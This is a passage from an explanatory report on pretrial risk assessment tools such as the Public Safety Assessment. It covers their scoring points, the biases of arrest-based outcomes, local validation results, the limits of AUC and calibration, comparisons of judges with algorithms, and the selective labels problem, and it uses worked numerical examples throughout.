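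Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may help them less. The records contain too little information to decide between them. When the researchers tried to isolate the effect of race statistically, its size and even its direction depended on which incidents they included. Their data also leave out crimes unknown to the police and record most Hispanic people as white. The 16 states covered do not include California, Texas, Florida or New York.

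These results do not mean that arrest data generally understate offending by Black people. For drug and traffic offences, where police go looking for crime, the researchers cite ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The PSA's new-crime outcome combines both kinds of offence, so errors in opposite directions might partly cancel out, or one might outweigh the other, and the balance could differ between cities.

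Police also arrest people who have done nothing. In the invented group, 100 of the 200 people with a new arrest or citation were not convicted, but some may still have committed the offence, since charges can also fail when a witness does not appear. Fogliato and colleagues could not identify wrongful arrests in their records, and they cite evidence that these may make up a considerable share of arrests even for the most serious crimes. Local police may also suspect someone on release more readily because they already know the person's name.

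### A score that looks calibrated

A score is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual ones. Most studies check this against arrests, but unequal detection can make the check unreliable. Suppose 400 released people have a score that means a 10 percent chance of a new arrest, and 200 of them live in each of two invented cities. The cities' detection rates are close to those for simple assault in Nashville and Memphis.

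| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| People with this score | 200 | 200 |
| Commit an offence | 40 | 80 |
| Share of offenders arrested | One half | One quarter |
| Arrested | 20 | 20 |
| Arrest rate | 10% | 10% |
| Offence rate | 20% | 40% |

The score is perfectly calibrated for arrests in both cities, yet people in City B offend twice as often. Unequal detection can also make equally risky people look different. If 40 people offended in each city, police would arrest 20 in City A and 10 in City B. A score that gave people in City A a 10 percent risk and people in City B a 5 percent risk would also be perfectly calibrated for arrests.

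Differences between cities may do little harm to how a score ranks defendants in City B, because a judge there compares only City B's defendants. Differences within a city are a bigger concern. If two people are equally likely to commit a violent crime, but one commits rapes and the other assaults, their risk of arrest will differ because rape so rarely leads to an arrest. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a score built on arrests may underestimate the danger from sex offenders for this reason. The criminal records that scores use as inputs have the same gaps, because they also begin with an arrest.

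More arrest data cannot reveal the problem. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that accuracy measured against a biased outcome is a poor guide to accuracy about crime. That is right, but they also claim that reliable figures exist only for arrests, not for who commits crimes. This is too strong for violence, because victim surveys ask about the offender. Fogliato and colleagues cite studies in which the racial make-up of violent offenders in those surveys roughly matched that of people arrested. This average match is reassuring about overall totals, but there could still be large errors for particular places and offences.

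### Other outcomes

Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes some wrongful arrests, but it also excludes guilty people whose victims would not testify. The count also depends on plea bargaining and prosecutors' choices, and a conviction may come long after the follow-up period has ended. Counting convictions also misses undetected crime, since a case normally has to begin with an arrest or citation.

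Many researchers prefer to count only violent arrests, arguing that police have less discretion over serious violence and that the public fears it most. The rates by offence above weaken the first argument but do not refute it, since the racial gaps for murder and rape were small. Violent arrests are also rare, which makes testing difficult. Among 478 women arrested in the first year of the Dane County trial, there were only 15 new violent crimes, too few for Greiner and colleagues to trust their own test. Some county officials also objected that the PSA's definition of violence wrongly included some offences and omitted others.

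Victim surveys capture crimes that nobody reported to the police, but researchers cannot match the answers to a particular person on release. They can therefore use the surveys to correct an overall rate but not to test an individual forecast. Self-reports of offending can be matched to individuals, but Fogliato and colleagues note that such data come mainly from young people in a few places. An adult with a pending case would also have good reason not to admit new offences.

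An arrest for an offence that can carry jail remains the most practical measure for routine use. It is available quickly and almost everywhere, and such arrests are common enough to analyse. Results are more convincing when they also hold for arrests for violent offences and for convictions, since each measure has different faults. All three miss crimes the police never learn about.

### Why missed court dates are separate

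Under the PSA's definition, a person fails to appear when they miss a court date while on release and a warrant for their arrest follows. Suppose 180 of the 1,000 released people fail to appear, and 80 of them are also among the 200 with a new arrest or citation. Then 300 people, or 30 percent, have some pretrial misconduct, and a third of those 300 missed court but had no new arrest or citation.

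A figure that combines missed court dates with new criminal cases can also hide a change or suggest the wrong one. After the Cook County reform, the share of released defendants who missed court rose from 17 to 20 percent, while the share with a new criminal case did not change. A study that measured only overall misconduct could have found an increase, and many readers would have taken that to mean more crime.

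Missed court dates can be miscounted as new crimes, because police may arrest people on warrants for failing to appear. Suppose 200 released defendants are arrested for new crimes and another 100 only miss court. If police arrest 60 of those 100 on warrants, a researcher who counts every jail booking as a new crime will find 260 offenders instead of 200. The word "crime" in a study can also mislead readers, since Kleinberg and colleagues use it as shorthand for failure to appear in their New York study.

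Missed court dates and new arrests also have different causes and call for different responses. Text reminders, which Dane County was sending during its trial, may help someone who forgets a court date but are unlikely to prevent a robbery. The PSA scores the two outcomes separately, and a defendant's age affects the new-arrest score but not the missed-court score. New York's flight-risk test also gives the distinction legal force.

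## How a risk score is built

### Nine facts about a person

Staff can score someone on the PSA using the person's age, current charge and criminal record, without an interview. The nine inputs are age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending at the time of arrest, any earlier misdemeanour conviction, any earlier felony conviction, the number of earlier violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. The PSA does not use race, employment, housing, drug use or mental health.

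Seven of the inputs count towards the new-crime scale. The points come from the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's 2020 scoring sheet.

| Input | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 22 or younger | 2 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 3 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | Yes | 1 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| | 3 or more | 2 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 | 1 |
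| | 2 or more | 2 |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | Yes | 2 |

The total runs from 0 to 13, and software converts it to a score from 1 to 6. No points gives a score of 1, one or two points give 2, three or four give 3, five or six give 4, seven or eight give 5, and nine or more give 6. According to *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), an earlier sentence counts only if it was for at least 14 days.

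Suppose police arrest Leo, who is 21, for theft. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, for which he paid a fine, and he has never missed court. He gets two points for his age, three for the pending charge and one for the conviction. These six points give him a new-crime score of 4. If he were 23 with the same record, he would have four points and a score of 3. If he were 21 but had missed one court date in the past two years, he would have seven points and a score of 5.

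On the missed-court scale, Leo gets one point for the pending charge and one for having a conviction. These two points convert to a score of 3 out of 6. One recent missed court date would add two points, and two or more would add four.

The PSA's violence scale gives a yes-or-no result, which its designers call a flag. A violent current charge adds two points, or three if the person is 20 or younger. A pending charge adds one point, as does having any earlier conviction, and earlier violent convictions add one or two more. Four points produce a flag. Leo has two points and no flag, but with the same history he would have four points and a flag if police had arrested him for an assault that injured someone.

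The current charge matters only on the violence scale, so a 30-year-old with no record who is arrested for murder gets the lowest possible scores for new crime and missed court, and no violence flag.

### Where the points came from

Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, two criminal justice researchers, finished the PSA in 2013. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* explains that they started with nine existing datasets, containing 1,515,051 cases from seven states, the federal courts and Washington, D.C. They kept the 746,525 cases in which the person had left jail at some point before trial and searched 960 possible risk factors for those that best predicted the three outcomes. Adding facts that require an interview, such as employment and residence, to the strongest factors from the records did not improve the predictions, according to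 North Carolina Courts' *Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* (2016).

The developers set the points using logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not, so a 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pending charge triples the odds of a new arrest and being under 23 doubles them. If someone with neither factor has a 10 percent chance of a new arrest, a pending charge alone raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Being under 23 alone raises them to 2 to 9, about 18 percent, and both factors together raise them to 6 to 9, or 40 percent.

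The multipliers, here 3 and 2, are called odds ratios. Lowenkamp told Stanford Law School (2019) that the developers had based the points on odds ratios and rounded them, to make scoring easier and to help the scale work in more places. Rounding loses some information, since odds ratios of 1.6 and 2.4 would both become 2. Adding the points also approximates the regression, in which the effects multiply. This may matter little for ranking people, but it means the points are not probabilities. To find out what a score means, researchers have to count the outcomes of people who received it.

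The Stanford factsheet gives those counts for the development data.

| Score | Failure to appear | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 23% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 31% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 35% | 48% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 40% | 55% | 11.1% |

A single missed court date would move Leo from 4 to 5 on the new-crime scale, and thus from a group with a 30 percent rate to one with a 48 percent rate. The violence flag starts at a score of 4, where the rate was barely higher than at 3. Seven percent of people had a flag. Of those flagged, 7.2 percent had a new violent crime on record, three times the 2.4 percent rate among everyone else. Still, about 93 of every 100 flags were false positives.

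These percentages may not hold in other courts. The North Carolina slides include results from an unnamed place where people with Leo's combination of scores had a new-crime rate of 12.8 percent, less than half the 30 percent in the table. Differences in police practice, follow-up or the definition of a new crime could contribute to the gap. The data are also old. The cases date from 2001 to 2011, and the points on the 2020 sheet are the same as those the Laura and John Arnold Foundation published in 2016.

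Another weakness is that the regression uses data only on released people. Suppose judges release men with a pending charge only when an employer vouches for them. The released men would then be safer than the jailed ones, and the regression would give a pending charge too few points.

### The local table

Each jurisdiction draws up its own table, often called a decision-making framework or release conditions matrix, to turn the two scores into a recommendation. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) explain in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the points are the same everywhere, but the table depends on local policies and values, state law and the money available for supervision. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), which helps courts adopt the PSA, suggests in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that judges, prosecutors, defence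 lawyers, police and jail staff fill in the table together.

For the theft arrest, Leo scores 3 for missed court and 4 for new crime. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, from the Superior Court and Probation Department of Calaveras County in rural California, puts him on the lowest level, with court reminders and no check-ins. Utah Courts' *Decision Making Framework Standard* (2018) would give him two phone contacts a month where the service exists. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* and New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) would each give him one phone call and one in-person meeting a month.

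The advice differs much more if the arrest is for a serious assault and Leo has a violence flag. New Orleans moves him up one level of supervision, to two meetings and two calls a month. In New Jersey, with the same scores, the flag and a violent charge together lead to "No Release Recommended" if the charge is serious enough for the law to allow detention. In the development data, 4.3 percent of released people with his violence score had a new violent crime, so New Jersey's advice reflects a judgment about how much risk to accept at least as much as it reflects a forecast.

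Charges can also override the scores. In an example from Utah Courts, a person's scores point to release without conditions, but the charge is on a "Hold or Max" list, which moves the recommendation to the strictest level. New Jersey recommends against release for anyone charged with murder, whatever the score. It does the same for people who already had charges pending from two separate arrests, provided the law allows detention for the new charge. These rules address the objection that a first-time murder defendant scores so low, but they also give more weight to an unproven charge chosen by the police or prosecutor.

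The guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR) holds that detention does not belong in the table, because the law decides who is eligible for it and the table should only match conditions to people a judge has already decided to release. New Jersey can reply that its statute requires a recommendation against release for some firearm charges. In *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment*, APPR also warns against automatic increases and red boxes, arguing that even people with the highest scores are more likely to succeed than to fail. The development data contradict this for new crime, since 55 percent of people with a score of 6 had a new crime.

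### Other designs

The Stanford factsheet listed four states that used the PSA statewide in 2019 (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah), along with large counties such as those around Chicago and Houston. In June 2026, Imai and colleagues wrote that dozens of jurisdictions were giving it to judges. Some places have built their own scores instead.

New York City's Release Assessment predicts only whether a person will return to court. This fits state law, which does not let judges detain people for being dangerous. Staff of the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit, interview people in the holding cells before their first appearance. They combine the answers with the person's criminal record into a score from 0 to 25, where higher scores mean a person is more likely to return. The inputs include recent convictions, pending cases, earlier warrants for missing court, how long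 the person has lived at recent addresses and whether they can be reached by phone. Each score corresponds to one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, consider all options, or no release on recognizance. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) report in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that 88 percent of the people in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023 received a recommendation of release on recognizance.

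For scores between 12 and 18, the recommendation also depends on the charge, and people accused of violent felonies need a higher score to get the most favourable recommendation. Goh and colleagues point out that people released on such charges are more likely than others to return to court. The stricter cut-off therefore reflects what the designers expected judges to accept, even though it contradicts the forecast.

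The New York developers, among them VanNostrand's firm, also tried to account for the missing outcomes of people who were detained. *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (Luminosity & the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, 2020) describes how they set aside 363,882 cases for models that estimated whether jailed people would have returned to court. These estimates are based on released people with similar records, so they cannot correct for information that only the judge had.

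The Personal Recognizance Interview & Needs Screen (PRINS), from King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, relies more on interviews. *Advancing pretrial assessments* (Hamilton, Ursino and Kigerl) reports that the developers used records of 28,147 local defendants, combined criminal history with circumstances that can change, and built separate models for men and women. PRINS predicts seven separate outcomes. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than the PSA, which seems to conflict with the PSA developers' finding that interviews added nothing. They could both be right, because the PSA team wanted factors that worked across hundreds of places, while PRINS had the advantage of local data. The separate models for men and women may also account for some of the gain. Judges could not use the results before the first evaluation (Hamilton, Ursino and Kigerl, 2023, *Evaluation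 of the King County's Pretrial Risk Assessment*).

Researchers have also used machine learning. In their New York study, Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a large set of decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are under 23 and then whether they have a pending charge, and assigns a risk to each final group. The computer adds many small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A pending charge can therefore add more to the risk at 19 than at 50, whereas on the PSA's new-crime scale it adds three points at any age. But no lawyer could work out the score on paper.

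Most of the tools that courts use are short point scales, far simpler than current AI systems, so their limits do not show what AI can do. None of the court tools described here uses a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, although a judge or clerk could consult one privately without leaving a trace in these documents. Imai and colleagues used language models in their research on Utah to account for what officers had written in their affidavits, but the files the judges saw contained nothing from such a model.

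### Checking a score

The maker of COMPAS keeps its formula secret, which a company can defend by arguing that the formula is its product. Outsiders can still test how accurate the scores are across a whole group, as ProPublica did by comparing them with later arrests. But without the formula, a defendant who suspects that a wrong entry raised their own score cannot work out how much difference it made.

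Public point scales avoid this problem. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must print a person's result on all nine inputs in every report, alongside the three scores. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency promises on its *Release Assessment* page that each assessment can be "inspected, challenged and corrected". According to the Sacramento County Probation Department (2022), California's legislature set out to expand the use of tools whose factors, weights and studies are public.

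But publishing the points does not explain every choice behind them. An earlier New York score screened people for supervised release. Lum and Shah (2019) report that its developers estimated a model of felony rearrest, then adjusted it by hand after input from the mayor's office to produce a "compromise" point system. A defendant could add up the points without knowing which came from data and which from negotiation.

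Errors in the record can matter more than the formula. Suppose a clerk attaches two of another man's missed court dates, both from the past two years, to Leo's file. His new-crime total rises from six points to eight and his missed-court total from two to six, so both scores become 5. In New Orleans, the recommendation for the theft arrest would change from monthly check-ins to a detention hearing. Errors can also make someone look safer, as when the software misses a conviction in another state and the person gets too few points. Utah's system could not produce a PSA for some people because it could not read their out-of-state records.

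The PSA's rules forbid staff to calculate scores by hand, and courts that write their own software must first run it on 200 test cases. These rules prevent arithmetic mistakes, but a score can still be wrong if the record it is based on is wrong. APPR itself warns that a faulty link to a records database can have "dire scoring consequences".

The main safeguard against a wrong record is that the defendant or a lawyer reads the printed inputs and objects. In Dane County, a lawyer sometimes opened the file for the first time during a hearing of a few minutes, which left little time to check the inputs. In the four Utah counties where judges decided from paper files, neither the defendant nor a lawyer could object before the first decision.

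## How accurate the scores are

A score can be a poor forecast even if the record it is based on has no errors. Researchers test scores with validation studies, in which they compare the scores of people whom judges released with what those people did before their cases ended. They check whether people with higher scores had the predicted outcome more often, and whether the rate at each score matched the expected rate.

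### Ranking and level

AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, with a tie counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. Suppose police rearrest two of five released people. Those two had scores of 5 and 2, and the other three had 4, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair a rearrested person with one who was not. The person with the 5 outranks all three of the others, which counts as 3. The person with the 2 ranks below the 4, ties with the other 2 and outranks the 1, which counts as 1.5. The AUC is therefore 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

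Calibration is how closely the risks a tool reports match the actual rates of new offences. AUC does not measure this. If a tool doubled every risk it reported, its AUC would stay the same, because the order of people would not change. A tool that reported the base rate for everyone would be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking people, with an AUC of 0.5. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. The PSA attaches no percentage to its scores, so the nearest check is to compare the rate of new offences at each score with the rate at that score in the development data.

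### What validation studies have found

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2021) and judged the results typically "good to excellent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put the AUCs at 0.64 to 0.73.

Three validations of the PSA have come out since the start of 2025. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) studied people released on recognizance. *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026) covered Multnomah County, Oregon, which includes Portland. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico.

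| AUC | Sample | Missed court | New crime | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennington County | 4,570 cases | 0.55 | 0.63 | Not tested |
| Multnomah County | 7,077 people | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| New Mexico | 10,872 cases | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Researchers use different scales to describe AUCs, so their labels are less reliable than the numbers. An AUC of 0.66 is "good" on the scale used in Pennington County, "moderate" on the one in Multnomah County and "fair" on the one in New Mexico. Lovins and Magnuson report that most criminal justice tools fall between 0.60 and 0.70, and the new-crime results are ordinary by that standard. They are also in line with the twelve earlier PSA validations that Zottola and colleagues list. Seven of those had AUCs of at least 0.64 for new crime, and the other five were between 0.55 and 0.63.

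The next table gives the percentage of people with a new crime at each new-crime score.

| Score | Development data | Pennington County | Multnomah County | New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 15 | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 23 | 31 | 19 | 20 |
| 4 | 30 | 39 | 26 | 28 |
| 5 | 48 | 49 | 30 | 34 |
| 6 | 55 | 50 | 32 | 40 |

The rate rises with each step up in score in every column, so the ranking carries over to new places, but the rate at a given score does not. A score of 6 went with a 55 percent rate in the development data and a 32 percent rate in Multnomah County, perhaps partly because Lovins and Magnuson counted only arrests that led to a jail booking. In all three recent samples, most people with the highest score had no new crime on record, though in Pennington County the margin was less than one percentage point. This somewhat supports APPR's claim that even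 these people are more likely to succeed than to fail, which the development data had contradicted.

The scores predict missed court dates less well. In Pennington County, the rate rose only from 33 percent at the lowest missed-court score to 41 percent at the highest. In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues found that the rates were "surprisingly similar" across the scores. Rates of new crime and violent crime also rose only modestly with the scores there. Their best guess, which they call uncertain, is that the PSA could not classify risk well in that county.

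Record-keeping may have made the differences between low and high scores look smaller in both results. Pennington County's staff record only the first thing that goes wrong, so someone arrested in week two can't be counted as missing court in week six. If people with high scores are arrested sooner, more of their missed court dates go unrecorded. The county's totals also look doubtful. About 37 percent of people missed court and another 37 percent had a new arrest, which would leave about a quarter who did neither, but the report's summary puts that group at about two-thirds. In Dane County, Griffin and colleagues included anyone who spent at least one day out of jail, and someone out for only a few days has little chance to miss a hearing.

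New Mexico's better figures also call for some caution. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases and dropped four-fifths of them, largely because jail records in other districts were unreliable. They meant to exclude people who stayed in jail, but their table lists only 83 percent of the remaining cases as released.

In Multnomah County, the PSA was less accurate for people charged with felonies than for people charged with misdemeanours. Its AUC for the felony group was 0.59 for both missed court and new crime. Lovins and Magnuson suspect that felony cases last longer and so give everyone more time to miss court or commit a new crime. Felony charges can't fully explain the low AUCs, because New Mexico's sample consisted entirely of felony cases and had higher AUCs.

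### When the outcome is rare

The share of predictions that turn out right is the simplest measure of a forecast, but it is close to worthless for rare outcomes. If 3 percent of 10,000 released people would commit a violent crime, and a tool flags half of them and 15 percent of everyone else, its predictions are right about 84 percent of the time. Predicting that no one will commit a violent crime would be right 97 percent of the time, yet it would identify none of the 300 people who would.

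| | Would commit a violent crime | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 1,455 | 1,605 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 8,245 | 8,395 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flag is right is the number of correct flags divided by all flags:

(0.5 × 0.03) ÷ (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.97) ≈ 0.09

About 9 percent of the flags are correct, which means nearly ten false positives for each person correctly flagged. The flag still classifies 84 percent of the 10,000 people correctly. Flagging no one would classify 97 percent correctly but miss everyone the flag is meant to identify.

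The AUC, 0.675, also looks respectable. For a yes-or-no flag, it is the average of the share of offenders flagged (50 percent) and the share of everyone else left unflagged (85 percent). Flagged people are about five times as likely as the others to commit a violent crime, so the flag is informative. But for half of the flags to be right, with the same 150 offenders identified, only 150 of the 9,700 other people could be wrongly flagged. The share of them wrongly flagged would have to fall from 15 percent to about 1.5 percent.

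The PSA's real flag is worse than this invented one at identifying people who go on to offend. In New Mexico, 12.7 percent of flagged people had a new violent crime on record, against 4.7 percent of the rest. Those rates imply that about 28 percent of the people with a new violent crime had been flagged. In Multnomah County, the rates were 10.1 and 5.8 percent, and only about 11 percent of the people with a new violent crime had been flagged. The county had decided not to show judges the flag, and Lovins and Magnuson endorse that decision.

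Some critics argue that violent crime before trial is too rare for anyone to predict. Desmarais et al., in a separate defence of pretrial tools, reply that the tools predict it much better than chance and about as well as risk tools do in other settings. A score can still rank people by risk when the crime is rare, and in New Mexico the flagged group was more dangerous. But because violent crime is so rare, nearly all the people in even the riskier group will commit none. And Multnomah County's flag, at 0.52, was barely better than chance even at ranking people.

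### People against algorithms in the laboratory

In 2018 Dressel and Farid published an experiment suggesting that people forecast no worse than the scores, so a score with a modest AUC may not improve on human judgment. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and used defendants from ProPublica's COMPAS data. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reuses their results, reports that in the version where the case files left out race, 400 people each read 50 files from a set of 1,000 and predicted whether each defendant would be rearrested within two years.

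These laypeople were about as accurate as COMPAS. *AgenticSimLaw* (2026) reports in its review of earlier work that a simple linear model with only two inputs was also about as accurate. The result became one of the most cited arguments for abolishing risk scores.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. In three other datasets, however, algorithms predicted better than people. The gap was especially wide when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right, which participants in the original study were. Algorithms also did better than people when the files contained more risk factors.

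The feedback matters because 47 percent of the defendants in the original test set had been rearrested. A participant who sees the answer after every file can soon learn to predict rearrest for about half of the defendants. Judges rarely get such feedback, so the condition without it is closer to a courtroom. The finding on richer files counts against the expectation that more information gives people an advantage, though the added information was recorded risk factors and not a victim's account or a lawyer's argument.

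None of this shows that algorithms beat judges, who have experience that online participants lack. In *Empirical Evidence*, Zottola, Massey and colleagues (2025) summarise for judges a meta-analysis of 31 studies, which found that risk tools predicted violence and other offending better than people, including experts, did without one. The studies concern offending in general, not bail in particular. Two of the four people who wrote the summary also wrote the Pennington County validation, so they work on these tools for a living, but they called the missed-court scale there unfit for setting release conditions.

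### Whether better models would help

Machine learning could recover some of the information that a point scale such as the PSA loses, but so far the gains have been small or uncertain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence mixed, and suggest that machine learning helps most with rich data such as text, sound or images, whereas crime prediction usually relies on a short list of facts such as age and past charges. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, found that logistic regression and more complex methods such as random forests, which average many decision trees, performed about equally well.

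More and better records can improve accuracy where a more complex formula does not. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. They wrote a program that used the legal definition of reoffending to label old cases automatically. This gave them 17,542 releases, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's current training data, which they used to build point scales with whole-number weights that were significantly more accurate than the existing tool. They predicted return to prison within five years of release, so the gain may be a different size for pretrial scores.

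Two recent tests of language models fit the same pattern. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a model's general knowledge could add to the recorded facts in predicting reoffending among defendants in a sentencing study. It added nothing, but none of the recorded facts predicted much in that data set either, so the model had little useful information. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used new information, the written exchanges of people in a low-security correctional facility. Measures that a language model drew from those texts predicted reoffending strongly, in a setting where the other records gave little information. Courts have no such archive on someone arrested the night before, but they do have police affidavits, and neither test shows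 how much a language model could learn from those about rearrest before trial.

Any model would make some errors, however complete the defendant's file, because the outcome is partly chance. Whether Leo, the 21-year-old with a pending charge, gets into a fight in March may depend on who walks into the bar. The fight enters the data as a new crime only if it leads to an arrest, which also depends partly on luck.

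Chance can keep the AUC low even when a tool estimates everyone's risk correctly. Suppose half of all released people have a true 10 percent risk of rearrest, half have a true 30 percent risk, and a perfect tool identifies which half each person is in. Out of 200 people, police would rearrest 10 from the first half and 30 from the second. The high-risk half would contain 75 percent of the rearrested people and about 44 percent of the others. The AUC would be 0.66, the same as the PSA's in Multnomah County, although nobody could improve on this tool without foreseeing chance events.

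The PSA may still fall short of the highest possible AUC, since real risks may be much more spread out than 10 and 30 percent. Nobody knows what that maximum is for real defendants. Researchers can estimate it roughly by adding information and fitting more flexible models until the AUC stops rising, but a new kind of record might always raise the AUC further.

### From a group to a person

Lovins and Magnuson caution courts that the PSA describes patterns among groups and does not give an actual probability for a single person. A stronger version of this objection holds that a group rate gives no information about an individual. On this view, Leo will either be arrested or not, and the 30 percent arrest rate among people with his score is a fact about those people, not about him.

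The stronger version rules out every other forecast too. A judge who worries about Leo's pending charge is also relying on how other people with pending charges have behaved, but from memory and without counting. A doctor who tells a patient the odds of surviving an operation is relying on hospital records of other patients. Group rates also help in choosing between individuals. If a judge in New Mexico could release only one of two people, and knew only that one had a new-crime score of 1 and the other a 6, releasing the first would mean an 8 percent risk instead of a 40 percent one.

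Part of the objection still holds, because Leo belongs to many groups whose rates can differ. People with his new-crime score had a rate of 39 percent in Pennington County and 26 percent in Multnomah County, and those who also have a steady job may have another rate again. A calibrated score of 20 percent could include some people whose risk is 10 percent and others whose risk is 30 percent. Large samples do not solve this problem. In New Mexico, the 95 percent confidence interval for people with a score of 6 runs from 37 to 44 percent, but that range describes uncertainty about the group's average, and individual risks could vary far more widely.

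The choice of model raises a similar problem, because two equally accurate models can put the same person in different risk groups. Singh and Castillo tested how often this happens with their Catalan data. Models that performed about equally well agreed with each other substantially more than in the theoretical worst case. When models disagree about a person, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest risk that any model assigns. A prisoner then can't be rated high risk merely because the designers chose one good model over another. The rule produces some additional false negatives, since it can only lower a person's risk rating.

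## Comparing judges with algorithms when the jailed have no outcomes

A comparison of judges and algorithms has to cover the people jailed as well as those released, because choosing whom to hold is a large part of a bail judge's job. The jailed have no recorded outcomes, or "labels", which researchers call the selective labels problem. They have found several ways to reduce the resulting uncertainty, but each depends on assumptions about how judges work.

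### Forty people in jail

Suppose 100 people have the same risk score. A judge frees 60 of them, and police rearrest 12, a rate of 20 percent. The rate for the whole group also depends on how many of the 40 in jail would have been rearrested if freed.

| Assumption about the 40 jailed people | Rearrests among them if released | Rate for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None would be rearrested | 0 | 12% |
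| They are like the 60 released people | 8 | 20% |
| They are twice as risky | 16 | 28% |
| All would be rearrested | 40 | 52% |

The 20 percent figure is right if the judge chose among these people for reasons unrelated to risk. The 28 percent figure could be right if the judge jailed people because of something the score leaves out, such as a victim's account of threats. The court's records would look the same in either case. If the county relied on the 20 percent figure and released everyone, it could have 28 rearrests instead of the expected 20.

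If an algorithm would jail one of the 60 people whom the judge released, researchers can look up what that person did, but if it would free one of the 40 whom the judge jailed, they have to estimate what that person would have done.

Kleinberg and colleagues built a model for New York City with an AUC of 0.707 among released people, but they explain that this number can't show whether the model would improve on the judges. Even a model with a very high AUC could not do better than judges who already jailed exactly the riskiest people, whereas a weak model could do better than judges who jailed people at random.

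The simplest remedy is to assume that jailed people are like released people with the same recorded facts, as the developers of New York City's Release Assessment did. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that if judges acted on information missing from the records, this assumption can distort both a score's predictions and its evaluation. The cautious alternative is to report a range, like the 12 to 52 percent above. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still obtains a single answer only by assuming that the recorded facts account for any difference between jailed and released people, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Without those assumptions, it gives only partial answers.

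The second assumption fails if judges jail nearly everyone of a certain kind, as De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. They propose filling the gap by counting people whom almost all judges would jail as people who would have had the bad outcome. This assumes that judges are right whenever they agree, so it could not reveal a mistake that they all share.

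### Outcomes from lenient judges

Data from a more lenient judge in the same courthouse can narrow the range. Suppose the court assigns cases at random, and the lenient judge frees 80 of every 100 people with this score, of whom police rearrest 16. The two judges' groups should be alike on average, so the strict judge's 100 people should also include at least 16 who would be rearrested if released. The outcomes of the 20 people the lenient judge jailed are unknown, so the total could be at most 36. The range therefore shrinks from 12–52 percent to 16–36 percent.

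*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses lenient judges' decisions to compare an algorithm directly with a stricter judge. The method, called contraction, starts with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm ranks these people by risk, and researchers remove the riskiest until the share of the lenient judges' defendants still free equals the strict judge's release rate. They then compare the outcomes of the two released groups.

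In the earlier invented example, Judge Baker released 90 of 100 people, and police rearrested 15 of them. Judges Allen and Clark each released 70, but Clark ranked people no better than chance. Suppose an algorithm removes 20 people from the 90 Baker released, and police had rearrested 6 of those 20.

| How the 70 released people were chosen | Rearrested |
|---|---|
| By Clark | 14 |
| From Baker's 90, by removing 20 at random | About 12 |
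| By Allen | 10 |
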